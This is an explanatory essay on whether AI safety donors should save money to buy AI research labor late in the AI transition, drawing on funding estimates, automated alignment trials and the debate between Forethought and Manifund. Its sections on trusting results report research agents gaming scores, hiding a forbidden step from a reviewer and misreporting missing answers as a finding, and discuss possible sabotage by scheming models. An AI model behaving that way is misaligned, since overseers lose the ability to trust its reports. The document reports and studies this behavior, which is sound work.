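# Saving money to buy AI labor for safety research late in the AI transition

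## What is the proposal, and where did it come from?

A donor who wants to reduce the dangers of advanced AI can fund safety research now. Most of that money pays the salaries of people who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, how to notice when they don't, and how to keep control of systems that nobody can fully trust. The donor could instead invest the money until AI systems can do much of this research, and then spend it on AI labor. Since late 2025, a small group of funders and researchers has publicly debated whether to wait, with tens of billions of dollars at issue.

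Paying for an AI system means paying for computing power, or *compute*. A donor can buy chips, rent time on them, or pay a developer to use a model that runs on the developer's own chips. Developers use compute to create a model, which is called *training*, and again to run it, which is called *inference*. *AI labor* is research or other work that AI systems do and that somebody pays for as inference. A customer can double it by running twice as many copies of the model, provided the chips exist and the developer will sell, whereas a research institute that wants to double its staff has to find, hire and train people.

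The argument for waiting rests on a forecast that if AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, each generation can speed up the making of the next, and capability could grow very fast. This is called an *intelligence explosion*. *Crunch time* is the period, perhaps only months long, when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research but is not yet beyond human control. AI labor would then be more useful than ever before, but there would be very little time left to use it. In this debate, a *reserve* is philanthropic money that a donor keeps invested to spend during crunch time.

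### From preparing people to holding money

The term "crunch time" was in use before anyone proposed saving money for it. In 2021 Eli Tyre discussed a claim then common among researchers in AI alignment (the part of safety research concerned with an AI system's goals) that most alignment work will be done in the last few years before very powerful AI. Tyre asked how people should prepare for this "final crunch time", which would last from a few months to a few years. He suggested that researchers secure access to the most capable systems, study the relevant fields early, find out how much rest they need, and practice picking up new AI tools, which might by then appear every month. Money hardly came up, though one reader remarked that funding would be available if alignment became a last-minute crisis, an early version of an objection that donors now have to answer. Another reader asked who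 would declare that crunch time had begun.

The spending plan appeared in a podcast interview with Ajeya Cotra by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. It was recorded on October 20, 2025, and released in February 2026. Cotra was then a senior advisor at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and had led its technical safety grantmaking in 2024. Wiblin suggested that the funder's best move might be to have "billions of dollars waiting" for crunch time and then spend them very quickly on compute. Cotra agreed, with qualifications. More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money was going to salaries for people doing research, policy analysis and advocacy. Cotra argued that in a few years AI systems might do this work better than most of the human grantees, and that the money should then mostly buy API credits (prepaid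 use of a developer's model) or rented time on GPUs, the chips that run the models.

Cotra's proposal extends to philanthropy a plan that the AI companies already have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety plans that they will rely increasingly on AI systems to make later AI systems safe. Cotra thought this plan was most likely to fail because the companies wouldn't do much of it. None had said what fraction of its AI labor it would move to safety, and each would be under heavy pressure from competitors. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might put 100 of them on safety. An outside funder could therefore add to that work. Besides alignment, Cotra's list of things to buy included finding and patching software flaws before attackers do, defenses against engineered diseases, and tools that help people negotiate and reason together.

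Zach Stein-Perlman supplied the arithmetic in a short 2026 note, written before Anthropic listed its shares. Stein-Perlman could think of only two things that might absorb almost unlimited sums: AI inference for safety work during an intelligence explosion, and control of distant galaxies afterwards, if property rights survive. Stein-Perlman rated the galaxies below present-day grants, called the case for buying AI labor very uncertain, and doubted that anyone could yet say how to spend $10 billion on it well. Even while taking the AI-labor idea seriously, Stein-Perlman advised giving more now and saving less, expecting funding to grow soon anyway.

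The open disagreement began in the summer of 2026. On July 30, Forethought released *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, in which its researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson set out the case that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, not before it. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, arguing that donors should spend while humans still have some power in the world.

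### What Cotra's plan requires

Cotra said the plan would be useful only if there is a period when AI systems are good enough to transform safety research but not yet uncontrollable, and if that period lasts at least six months or a year without heroic efforts to slow things down. If AI instead passes some threshold and becomes vastly superhuman within days or weeks, the reserve would be useless.

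People also have to notice the window as it approaches. Cotra doubted that benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) would help much, because models keep reaching the top of each one without people becoming alarmed. The clearest sign would be researchers inside an AI company making discoveries faster than before, but that sign comes late, and companies have commercial reasons to keep it quiet. A donor holding a reserve therefore depends on information they may not get.

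Finally, the AI systems must be good at more than AI research. Cotra described an unlucky scenario in which they become brilliant at tasks like making the next model learn from less data, but remain poor at everything else until the last moment. Everyone would know that crunch time had come, but nobody could use the available AI for protection. Cotra thought this was a real danger for work such as moral philosophy or policy design, where current systems helped much less than they did with code. The danger is smaller for technical safety research, much of which looks like ordinary machine-learning research. AI that is good at AI research could also train models for the missing skills. Some protective work will not fit into a short window, however capable the AI is. Stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines has a long lead time, so Cotra would have people start on it now.

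Even if all this holds, a funder would have to act faster than funders usually do. Wiblin imagined running a foundation when the signs appeared and hesitating for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra found that entirely plausible. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually found a grant and persuaded a manager, who persuaded someone more senior, through as many as four layers. Nobody would trust that process with a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor. Cotra saw a particular difficulty if AI became excellent at mathematics or technical safety work while still being bad at grantmaking, because the foundation's staff would not see in their own daily work that the time had come.

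Summaries of the plan as "save for crunch time" tend to omit two of Cotra's caveats. Cotra said that funders "absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time to do anything at all". In Cotra's view, they should keep testing how much of their grantees' work AI can do, spend heavily wherever it starts to do the work well, and track what share of their giving goes to inference, to see whether it is rising on schedule. Open Philanthropy was already paying for many grantees' AI subscriptions and API credits. Under this plan, spending on AI labor rises over several years, and a reserve pays for the steep increase at the end.

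Cotra also did not regard a one-year rush as a good outcome. Given a clear warning, Cotra would vote to stretch the transition to ten or twenty years, preferably by advancing gradually, since a pause followed by a restart could end in a sudden jump. Buying AI labor is then partly a proposal for how to use the time that a slowdown gains. It also makes slowing down a matter of degree, because AI labor used for protection is unavailable for building stronger AI.

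### Where the money comes from

Stein-Perlman estimated that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety philanthropy, mostly from shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose founders and early staff include many people with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Stein-Perlman also mentioned another person's estimate of about $40 billion. Safety nonprofits were together spending about $1 billion a year, and Stein-Perlman thought that the next dollar already did several times less good than the average one, and that doubling spending would roughly halve the next dollar's value again. Stein-Perlman concluded that there was about thirty times more money than safety organizations could use. That ratio assumes that $2 billion set aside now would cover $1 billion a year for eight years, which would require investment returns of roughly 50% a year or more.

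Anthropic then went public, selling shares at $83 on November 18, 2026. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, roughly four times its valuation in its February fundraising. Canelakes (2026) reviewed the charitable commitments attached to those shares in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The table restates them all at the $83 price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
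| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | Within 365 days of the listing, part of it at around 180 days |
| Shares that employees have pledged | about $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of employees' pledges | about $46 billion | No date given |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (5% of the company) | about $70 billion | No timetable announced |

Very little of this is earmarked for AI safety. The founders can legally revoke their pledges, which name no recipients. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house, and suggests that the fund might make large gifts to traditional nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or respond to AI's effects on jobs. Without the fund, the other three rows total about $178 billion. More than half of that would have to go to AI safety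 to reach Stein-Perlman's $100 billion, and less than a quarter to reach the $40 billion estimate. The lower figure looks safer to plan on. Employees could add to the pool. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts their combined equity at $232 billion, about ten times what they have pledged.

The value also changes from day to day with the share price. The shares first traded publicly at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.91 by November 24, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). A $10 change in the share price changes the value of the founders' pledge alone by about $13 billion, which is more than safety nonprofits would spend in a decade at their current rate.

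Some shareholders can already sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule from the prospectus. Current and former staff, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. Another 1.3 billion shares can be sold in four batches between December 15 and February 2, 2027, and 1.7 billion more after the company reports its 2026 results. Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that many employees still cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The founders must wait longest, though each sold about $280 million of stock in the listing itself. Together, the seven founders received nearly $2 billion in cash, equal to two years of the safety nonprofits'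 current spending.

So the large sums become available during 2027, and there are few people to give them away. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimated in early 2026 that between 30 and 60 people in the world were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and made more than $140 million of grants that year. Pollard reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organization wanted to spend faster because of the incoming money. Other donors will have to decide within months whether to build up the capacity to spend faster too or to leave their shares invested.

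Saving money to buy AI labor late in the AI transition makes sense only if three things are true. First, spending on compute has to produce safety research, which it won't if progress is limited by human judgment or slow experiments. Second, a dollar saved has to do more good than a dollar spent today, after accounting for investment growth, other funders spending at the same time, and opportunities lost by waiting. Third, funders outside the AI companies have to be able to buy the labor, even though by then a developer may keep its best model to itself or charge more than any foundation can pay.

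## Will money for compute turn into safety research?

Safety researchers use computing power in two ways. *Experiment compute* trains and tests the models under study. For example, a team that wants to know whether a training method makes a model more honest has to train the model and then question it. Compute for AI labor runs the AI systems that do the research. Donors pay for both in the same ways, so they are easy to confuse.

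Advocates of saving expect safety research to become *compute-bound*, meaning that an extra dollar achieves more when spent on compute than on people. One participant in a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, about whether AI companies will use human-level AI for alignment research, argued what sounds like the opposite. The participant said that capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, needs far more compute than most safety research, and could think of no safety experiment approaching the scale of training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). A surge of AI researchers might therefore help safety research more than capabilities research, because capabilities researchers would soon be waiting for chips.

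Both can be right, because the LessWrong argument is about compute for experiments. If safety research is short of labor and AI systems can supply it, a donor can add labor by buying compute to run them.

In *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* (November 2025), the pseudonymous writer GradientDissenter estimated how much money experiment compute, hiring and AI labor could each absorb. The guess for experiment compute was about $100 million a year, a rate at which a $40 billion reserve would last 400 years. Researchers outside the AI companies didn't feel short of compute, but those inside got a lot of value from having plenty, and GradientDissenter suspected that the outside researchers lacked imagination. Hiring could absorb more, but even in GradientDissenter's most optimistic scenario, $7 billion a year would hire only about 250 people away from AI companies. AI labor could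 absorb almost unlimited money once AI systems could do safety research, which GradientDissenter wrote they could not yet do.

The $100 million guess will probably be too low after that change, since more researchers will want to run more experiments. Some of those experiments could be very large. Anthropic researchers cataloguing the concepts inside one of their models wrote that finding all of them would take much more compute than training the model did.

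### What AI researchers have done so far

Two trials at Anthropic in 2026 tested whether AI systems can do alignment research. The April trial studied how people might supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model stood in for the human supervisors. It labeled training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model had to learn from those labels. Methods were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the small model's performance and what the larger model achieves with correct labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and closed 97%. Inference and experiments cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 per hour of work by each copy.

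The result didn't carry over to a real product. When the team tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted the method badly, but also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to find them. Cheap experiments on small models may therefore need expensive confirmation on large ones, and experiment compute could then become a real constraint.

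In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy would propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and send the result to a separate evaluator that never revealed the test questions. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the copies didn't know existed. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

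The team also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their methods covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the AI, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent's inference cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of Opus 4.8 that brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten failures, using only about 2,400 examples. This partly addresses the disappointment in April.

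GradientDissenter's "not yet" is therefore out of date for safety problems where an agent can use a score to check whether it is succeeding. AI systems can also complete longer tasks of this kind than before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measures models' *time horizons*. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

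Ordinary research is messier than METR's checkable tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A donor who used the benchmark estimates to budget for AI labor would expect far too much from it.

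### What $1 billion would leave scarce

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use, so $1 billion would pay for 10,000 such efforts. (That is roughly $1,700 an hour, about 75 times the rate in the April trial, so the number of projects a billion dollars buys depends heavily on how hard they are.)

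The donor would first need 10,000 questions worth asking. HAWK made an excellent target because it had an exact public specification and cryptographers agree on what counts as breaking a signature scheme. Few open problems in AI safety are like that. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Africa argued that the main bottleneck is formalization, the work of turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to test. For example, a researcher would have to define deception by an AI well enough to write a test for it and trust that the test measures the right thing. Africa expected AI to speed up this work about twofold at best before late 2027, and judgment about which directions matter to be the last thing AI takes over. Africa also admitted that the quantitative evidence on formalization was thin.

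Most of the newer evidence supports Africa. In one task in METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that humans still play a pivotal part in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. This weakness matters because the successes in April and August both depended on tests that people had designed. Wen and colleagues themselves expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and trying ideas to designing evaluations.

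Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found similar weaknesses when it gave models its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little output that 22% of runs produced no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the group's standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work.

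People may already be less necessary for choosing a method than for choosing a problem. In the April trial, agents with no assigned starting point converged on a few approaches, and agents with distinct starting points did better. In the August trial, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. People still chose the problem and the measure of success in both trials.

Next, somebody has to check the answers. If each of 10,000 results took an expert a week to check, the work would occupy 200 experts for about a year. Cotra said in the 80,000 Hours interview that if people check everything, research can go no faster than the checking, and if they don't, they may hand AI systems the power to take over. People can avoid this dilemma only where checking a result takes much less work than finding it, as is often the case in cryptography.

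Money also does little to speed up work that has to happen in order. Given enough chips, all 10,000 efforts could run at once and finish within three days. But if each effort depended on the previous one's answer, only about 73 would fit in a six-month crunch time, costing a total of $7.3 million.

Some steps are slower still. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, lists improvements to hardware and physical security that might take months or years, changes in a company's habits, and large training runs that need chips the rest of the company also wants. Some research also has to wait for other research, because researchers need ways to tell whether a model recognizes a test before they can trust its good behavior on that test. The post recommends that researchers write up well-defined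 projects now for AI systems to carry out later, and asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of compute into a predictable gain.

### Which research speeds up first

Jan Wehner forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before most areas of safety research do. Wehner rated five areas of each on seven factors that affect how much AI can help, and combined the ratings into a score out of 10. Capabilities averaged 6.45 and safety 5.21. The quality of feedback influenced Wehner most. A researcher trying to make training more efficient can measure the saving, but one working on alignment theory has very little evidence of whether they are making progress. Safety scored better on experiment compute because it needs less, which was the point made in the LessWrong discussion.

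The forecast took about a week, and its scores average Wehner's own ratings with those of three chatbots, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Readers also raised points on the other side. One argued that much alignment research needs only tasks that last minutes or hours, whereas measuring capabilities progress will require longer and longer tests as the systems improve. Another pointed out that quantity can matter more than quality in some safety work. For example, thousands of clumsy examples of an AI inserting a backdoor into software are useful for research on controlling AI, even if none would fool an expert. Wehner liked this point and added it to the forecast as a possible factor.

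Capabilities research has started to speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. That is well short of a tenfold speedup, and the estimate does not cover safety research.

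If Wehner is right, the unlucky scenario that Cotra feared for moral philosophy and policy design could extend to much of safety research. Wehner's main remedy is to give more safety problems a clear score. For now, people have to do most of that work before the AI labor is useful.

### Whether anyone could trust the results

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned, so researchers measure substitutes and reason from those. Some of that reasoning will be wrong in ways nobody notices, as happens with human research. But AI researchers built on the same model, with the same training, are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. In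 a safety case that rests on thousands of AI-written studies, errors could be connected in ways that no human reader would find.

This weakens the case for buying more AI labor to make up for the shortage of checkers. In the August trial, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed code written by other copies. It could catch broken rules, but it might have missed a mistaken assumption that all the copies shared.

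Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. In the April trial, agents found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, which let them score well without doing the task the researchers had set. *Aligning Autoresearch* adds that current research agents are not good enough at finding this kind of cheating when asked to look for it.

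Deliberate sabotage would be harder to handle. A model with its own goals might hold back its best safety ideas, or approve a safeguard it knows how to defeat. One reply in the discussion of Wehner's forecast is that there is a good chance human-level AI systems won't be scheming. Wehner found that dropping this factor left the forecast unchanged.

Hidden tests offer some protection in either case. An agent that does poor work on a measurable problem gets a poor score, and the donor can try another model. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for this reason. The danger is greatest where no such test exists, for instance in deciding whether the whole argument for a model's safety is sound. AI judgment is also weakest there, so AI labor will probably add least to that part of the work.

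### Grants that would test the premise

A member of Apollo Research has proposed a series of grants that would show funders how well compute turns into safety before they commit billions. A team first describes an automated process that it thinks will produce more safety when it gets more money. The team and the funder agree on a plot with money spent along the bottom and some measure of safety up the side, for instance the number of distinct and seriously misaligned tendencies found inside a model. They also agree in advance what the plot must show to unlock the next grant. The proposal gives these example amounts:

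| Grant | Total | Running the automated process | Staff and overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, for one year | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Second, if the plot meets the agreed condition | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| Third, if the gains continue with little slowdown | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million |

From the first grant to the third, the money for running the process grows 33-fold, while the money for staff and overhead grows fourfold. A team can spend in those proportions and keep improving only if compute can substitute for people, which is the premise. The third grant might follow the second within a few months, and a process that was still improving could then receive $1 billion. The three grants total $127 million, about an eighth of what safety nonprofits spend in a year.

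The team, or its AI systems, may learn to raise the measure without making anything safer. The Apollo author concedes this, and answers that if every measure ends up gamed, the funder has learned something and should stop. But that works only if somebody notices the gaming. Wen and colleagues found cheating they had not anticipated on a problem they had designed to resist it.

The August trial suggests two precautions. The funder could keep a test hidden from the team and release the next grant only if the score on that test also rises. The agreed measure should also combine several benchmarks, because Chen and colleagues found that methods agents had tuned on a single benchmark did not generalize.

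Neither precaution helps with research that can't be measured well. The Apollo author calls automating conceptual alignment research the "holy grail" for these grants, but finds current models much worse at it than their coding skill would suggest. The author would still fund attempts, and expects many to fail early.

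## Is a dollar saved for crunch time worth more than a dollar spent now?

Even if compute can buy good safety research, a donor still has to decide when to buy it. In a draft that Forethought showed to a few people, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which saw the draft, thinks 30–50% would be better. For a donor with $10 billion to give, that means $3–5 billion instead of $500 million over about three years.

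### The case for waiting

MacAskill and Davidson expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, for a donor who takes the prospect of transformative AI seriously. They think share prices do not yet reflect that prospect. At the low end of their range, the $9.5 billion the 5% donor holds back would grow to $95 billion.

They also expect the money to be easier to use later. Charities grow slowly today because good staff are hard to find, and AI systems that can fully replace human workers would remove that limit. Donors could then direct AI researchers to the fields they most want to see advance, which Forethought calls "differential intellectual development". Candidates include biodefense, information security and the study of what happens inside AI models. Others are neglected "armchair" subjects such as population ethics, which asks how to value lives that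 may never begin, and social choice theory, which asks how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Armchair subjects need little apart from thinking, which should suit AI labor, but they rarely have a clear test of a right answer, and AI research has so far been weakest where no such test exists.

Prices would change as well. Once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, anything that was expensive because it took years of expert work should become cheap relative to everything else. MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for people who adapt faster than large institutions do. They also don't think the money has to be spent before AGI (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can) arrives, because there would still be things worth funding afterwards. For example, they worry that only a small elite will get superintelligent medical,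 financial and strategic advice, and a donor with money left could help spread it more widely.

MacAskill makes an exception for grants that would let a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. These will often be the best use of money, better than ordinary donations or investment. The staged grants that the Apollo researcher proposed for testing automated safety work would probably qualify. MacAskill would also fund the good opportunities that exist today, which might absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

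MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $100,000 can put all of it into the best project available without using up the opportunity, but someone who tried to spend $10 billion this year would soon be funding much worse projects.

MacAskill and Davidson also have doubts about the large donor's case. New money may crowd out the saver's, a richer world may offer worse opportunities, and spending too much can attract grifters or distort a field. A donor's values can also change over a long wait. They suggest that donors could guard against this by irrevocably giving their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. MacAskill and Mia Taylor returned to that idea in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), where they discussed why wealthy donors should consider letting others do much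 of their giving.

MacAskill also worries that giving away large sums well may depend on lessons that people learn one after another in the real world, a process that no amount of AI labor can speed up. If so, a donor who waited for crunch time would have a huge budget but very little experience, which could defeat the whole argument for saving.

### Other donors own the same shares

Manifund accepts that AI investments could do extremely well, but objects that the people who will fund AI safety later already hold those investments, so their money will grow just as fast. Much of it is in shares of AI companies that the owners have promised to donate but cannot yet sell. Manifund imagines a donor whose $1 billion would be half of all the relevant philanthropy this year. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other people are preparing to give will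 also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. The donor's $10 billion would then be about 1% of a year's giving instead of half.

A short formula makes the disagreement exact. Suppose that every doubling of total giving does the same amount of good, which economists call logarithmic returns. The value of one more dollar is then *k* / *S*, where *S* is the total that everybody gives in a year and *k* measures how productive the opportunities are. If *R* is the growth of the donor's investment, saving a dollar beats spending it only when

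*R* × (*k* later / *S* later) > *k* now / *S* now

In Manifund's example, *R* is 10 and *S* rises 500-fold, from $2 billion to $1 trillion. Saving is therefore better than spending now only if *k* rises more than 50-fold.

The size of the investment return doesn't change that answer. Giving rises 500-fold because new donors multiply it by 50 and growth in the value of shares multiplies it by another 10. If shares grew 100-fold instead of 10-fold, the donor would have ten times as much money, but so would every other donor. High returns favor saving only to the extent that a donor's money grows faster than other donors'.

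The answer depends on how much other people will give, and an estimate of $100 billion a year looks too high. The pledges attached to Anthropic shares, excluding the company's own fund, total about $178 billion, so donors would have to give away more than half of that in a single year to reach $100 billion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimates the giving that depends on two AI companies' listings at $40 billion a year. The table shows how far *k* must rise under different assumptions, if all donors' investments grow at the same rate.

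| Assumption | Yearly giving now | Yearly giving later, at today's share prices | *k* must rise more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's example | $2 billion | $100 billion | 50-fold |
| Stan's figure | $2 billion | $40 billion | 20-fold |
| $100 billion safety pool, spent over five years | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20-fold |
| $40 billion safety pool, spent over five years | $1 billion | $8 billion | 8-fold |
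| Safety giving only doubles | $1 billion | $2 billion | 2-fold |

Stein-Perlman expected safety giving to reach about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's staff could sell their shares. If it stayed at that level, a modest improvement in giving opportunities would be enough to justify saving. Giving might stay low for some time, because donors don't always give money away as soon as they have it. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, has committed $25 billion without saying when it will spend it.

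The best choice for one donor also depends on what other donors do. If most large donors followed MacAskill's advice, good projects would lack funding now and a large amount of money would arrive later, so the next donor should spend immediately. If most of them spent quickly, money saved for later would be scarce and therefore valuable.

### How much better could the opportunities get?

If returns to research are logarithmic, cheaper AI labor does not raise *k*. A lower price lets everyone buy more research, but spending 1% more still buys only 1% more of it. For *k* to rise, each doubling of research has to matter more in crunch time than it does now. That could happen if crunch-time findings are applied directly to the systems that pose the danger, while many of today's findings concern models that will be obsolete by then.

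MacAskill and Davidson's point about hiring is stronger, because it challenges the assumption of logarithmic returns. Under that assumption, which matches Stein-Perlman's guess about safety grants today, doubling spending halves the value of the next dollar. If AI labor removes the hiring limit, that value may fall more slowly. If doubling spending reduced it by only about 30%, a 500-fold rise in giving would cut the next dollar's value about 23-fold, and *k* in Manifund's example would need to only slightly more than double. The investment return would also matter again. With 100-fold growth, saving would be better even if *k* fell by a quarter.

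AI labor would probably remove only part of the decline, however. Stein-Perlman gives two reasons for the decline. The first is that a growing field has to hire less able people, which AI could fix. The second is that even if everybody were equally able, the first hundred people would take the most important problems and leave lesser ones for the next hundred. Copies of a model will face the same shortage of important problems unless somebody finds new ones.

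### The returns are not guaranteed

A reader who strongly agreed with Manifund's post objected that MacAskill's case takes enormous investment returns for granted. Manifund defended MacAskill on this point, citing how well the obvious investments for anyone who expects powerful AI had done over the last couple of years. The reader, who holds as many AI shares as possible, replied that far more people would buy shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, if they were certain to keep rising fast.

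Anthropic's past gains make further large gains harder. A tenfold return from its offering price would make the company worth about $15 trillion, and a 100-fold return would make it worth $150 trillion, which is more than the world's annual output. An intelligence explosion might grow the economy enough to make that valuation plausible, but the biggest gains may then come late in the explosion or after it, when crunch time is over.

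Prices could also collapse. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on the draft reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that most safety funders are heavily exposed to such a fall, even Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's longest-standing donors, whose fortunes do not come mainly from staff shares in AI companies.

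According to another comment, a crash would probably mean that AI progress had slowed and that safety money was less urgently needed. That holds for a crash across the industry, but Chen raises the possibility that a government shuts down Anthropic in favor of a rival. AI would then keep advancing while much of the reserve disappeared. Donors can reduce this risk by swapping some of their Anthropic shares for other AI investments, without necessarily giving up much growth. One investor calculated that Nvidia shares bought half with borrowed money had returned about 120% a year since January 2021. That example was picked with hindsight, and borrowing that much could wipe out a reserve in a crash.

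### Early grants build later opportunities

Before Anthropic's listing, a post on LessWrong urged shareholders in leading AI companies to sell most of the shares they meant to donate and give away the money at once. Its writers called the post one-sided and were only somewhat confident of the conclusion. They compared a donation to a share with compound returns, because a new organization that gets money this year can hire, learn and build a reputation, and so use a much larger grant well in two years. They argued that if money becomes plentiful and good projects scarce, starting a project will have done more than enlarging it later.

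In the formula, this means that spending now raises *k* later. MacAskill accepts this by favoring grants that prepare for later giving, but treats them as a special category, while Manifund thinks they are mostly the same as ordinary donations. Almost any grant to a promising group gives it time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and gives the donor practice and results to learn from. Manifund doubts that donors can jump quickly from small donations to huge ones, though it names MacKenzie Scott, who has given away billions from an Amazon fortune, as the classic case of a donor who has.

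Manifund is probably right about young organizations and new lines of work. Its argument is less convincing for a fifth year of salaries at an established group, which may produce little that a later donor can build on.

Some opportunities expire, including elections. Manifund expected $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American elections and more in 2028, and considers it extremely valuable to have wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion. The 2026 vote is over, and a donor who holds nearly everything until 2030 will miss 2028 too. A larger donation later can't make up for the delay, because the law limits how much one person can give directly to a candidate. The LessWrong post also warns about donor-advised funds, where many Americans put money for later giving. These accounts bring an immediate tax deduction but can pay only certain kinds of charity. Those charities face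 tight limits on lobbying, and in the post's view some of the best opportunities are in politics.

A reader who had made that mistake and regretted it replied to the post, arguing that a year of waiting makes donors wiser. In the reader's example, which uses invented numbers, a dollar given to today's favorite project is worth as much as $1.70 given to that project next year. But money that can still go elsewhere is more useful than money promised to one project, so $1.40 of uncommitted money next year would do just as well. The donor should therefore wait if they expect to earn more than 40% in the year. Tenfold growth in three years is about 115% a year, well above that threshold.

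Others answered that donors mostly become wiser by seeing what happens when somebody spends money, so they would learn little if everyone waited. The 70% penalty for delay is also invented, and it would be far higher for a project that can only start now.

### Whether late money comes too late

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects MacAskill's position altogether. In a passage a reader quoted under Manifund's post, he argues that by the time the money has grown, either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and "funding will be abundant and the points of highest leverage will be gone". He allows for some hedging across futures, but adds that buying AI shares may itself bring the danger sooner.

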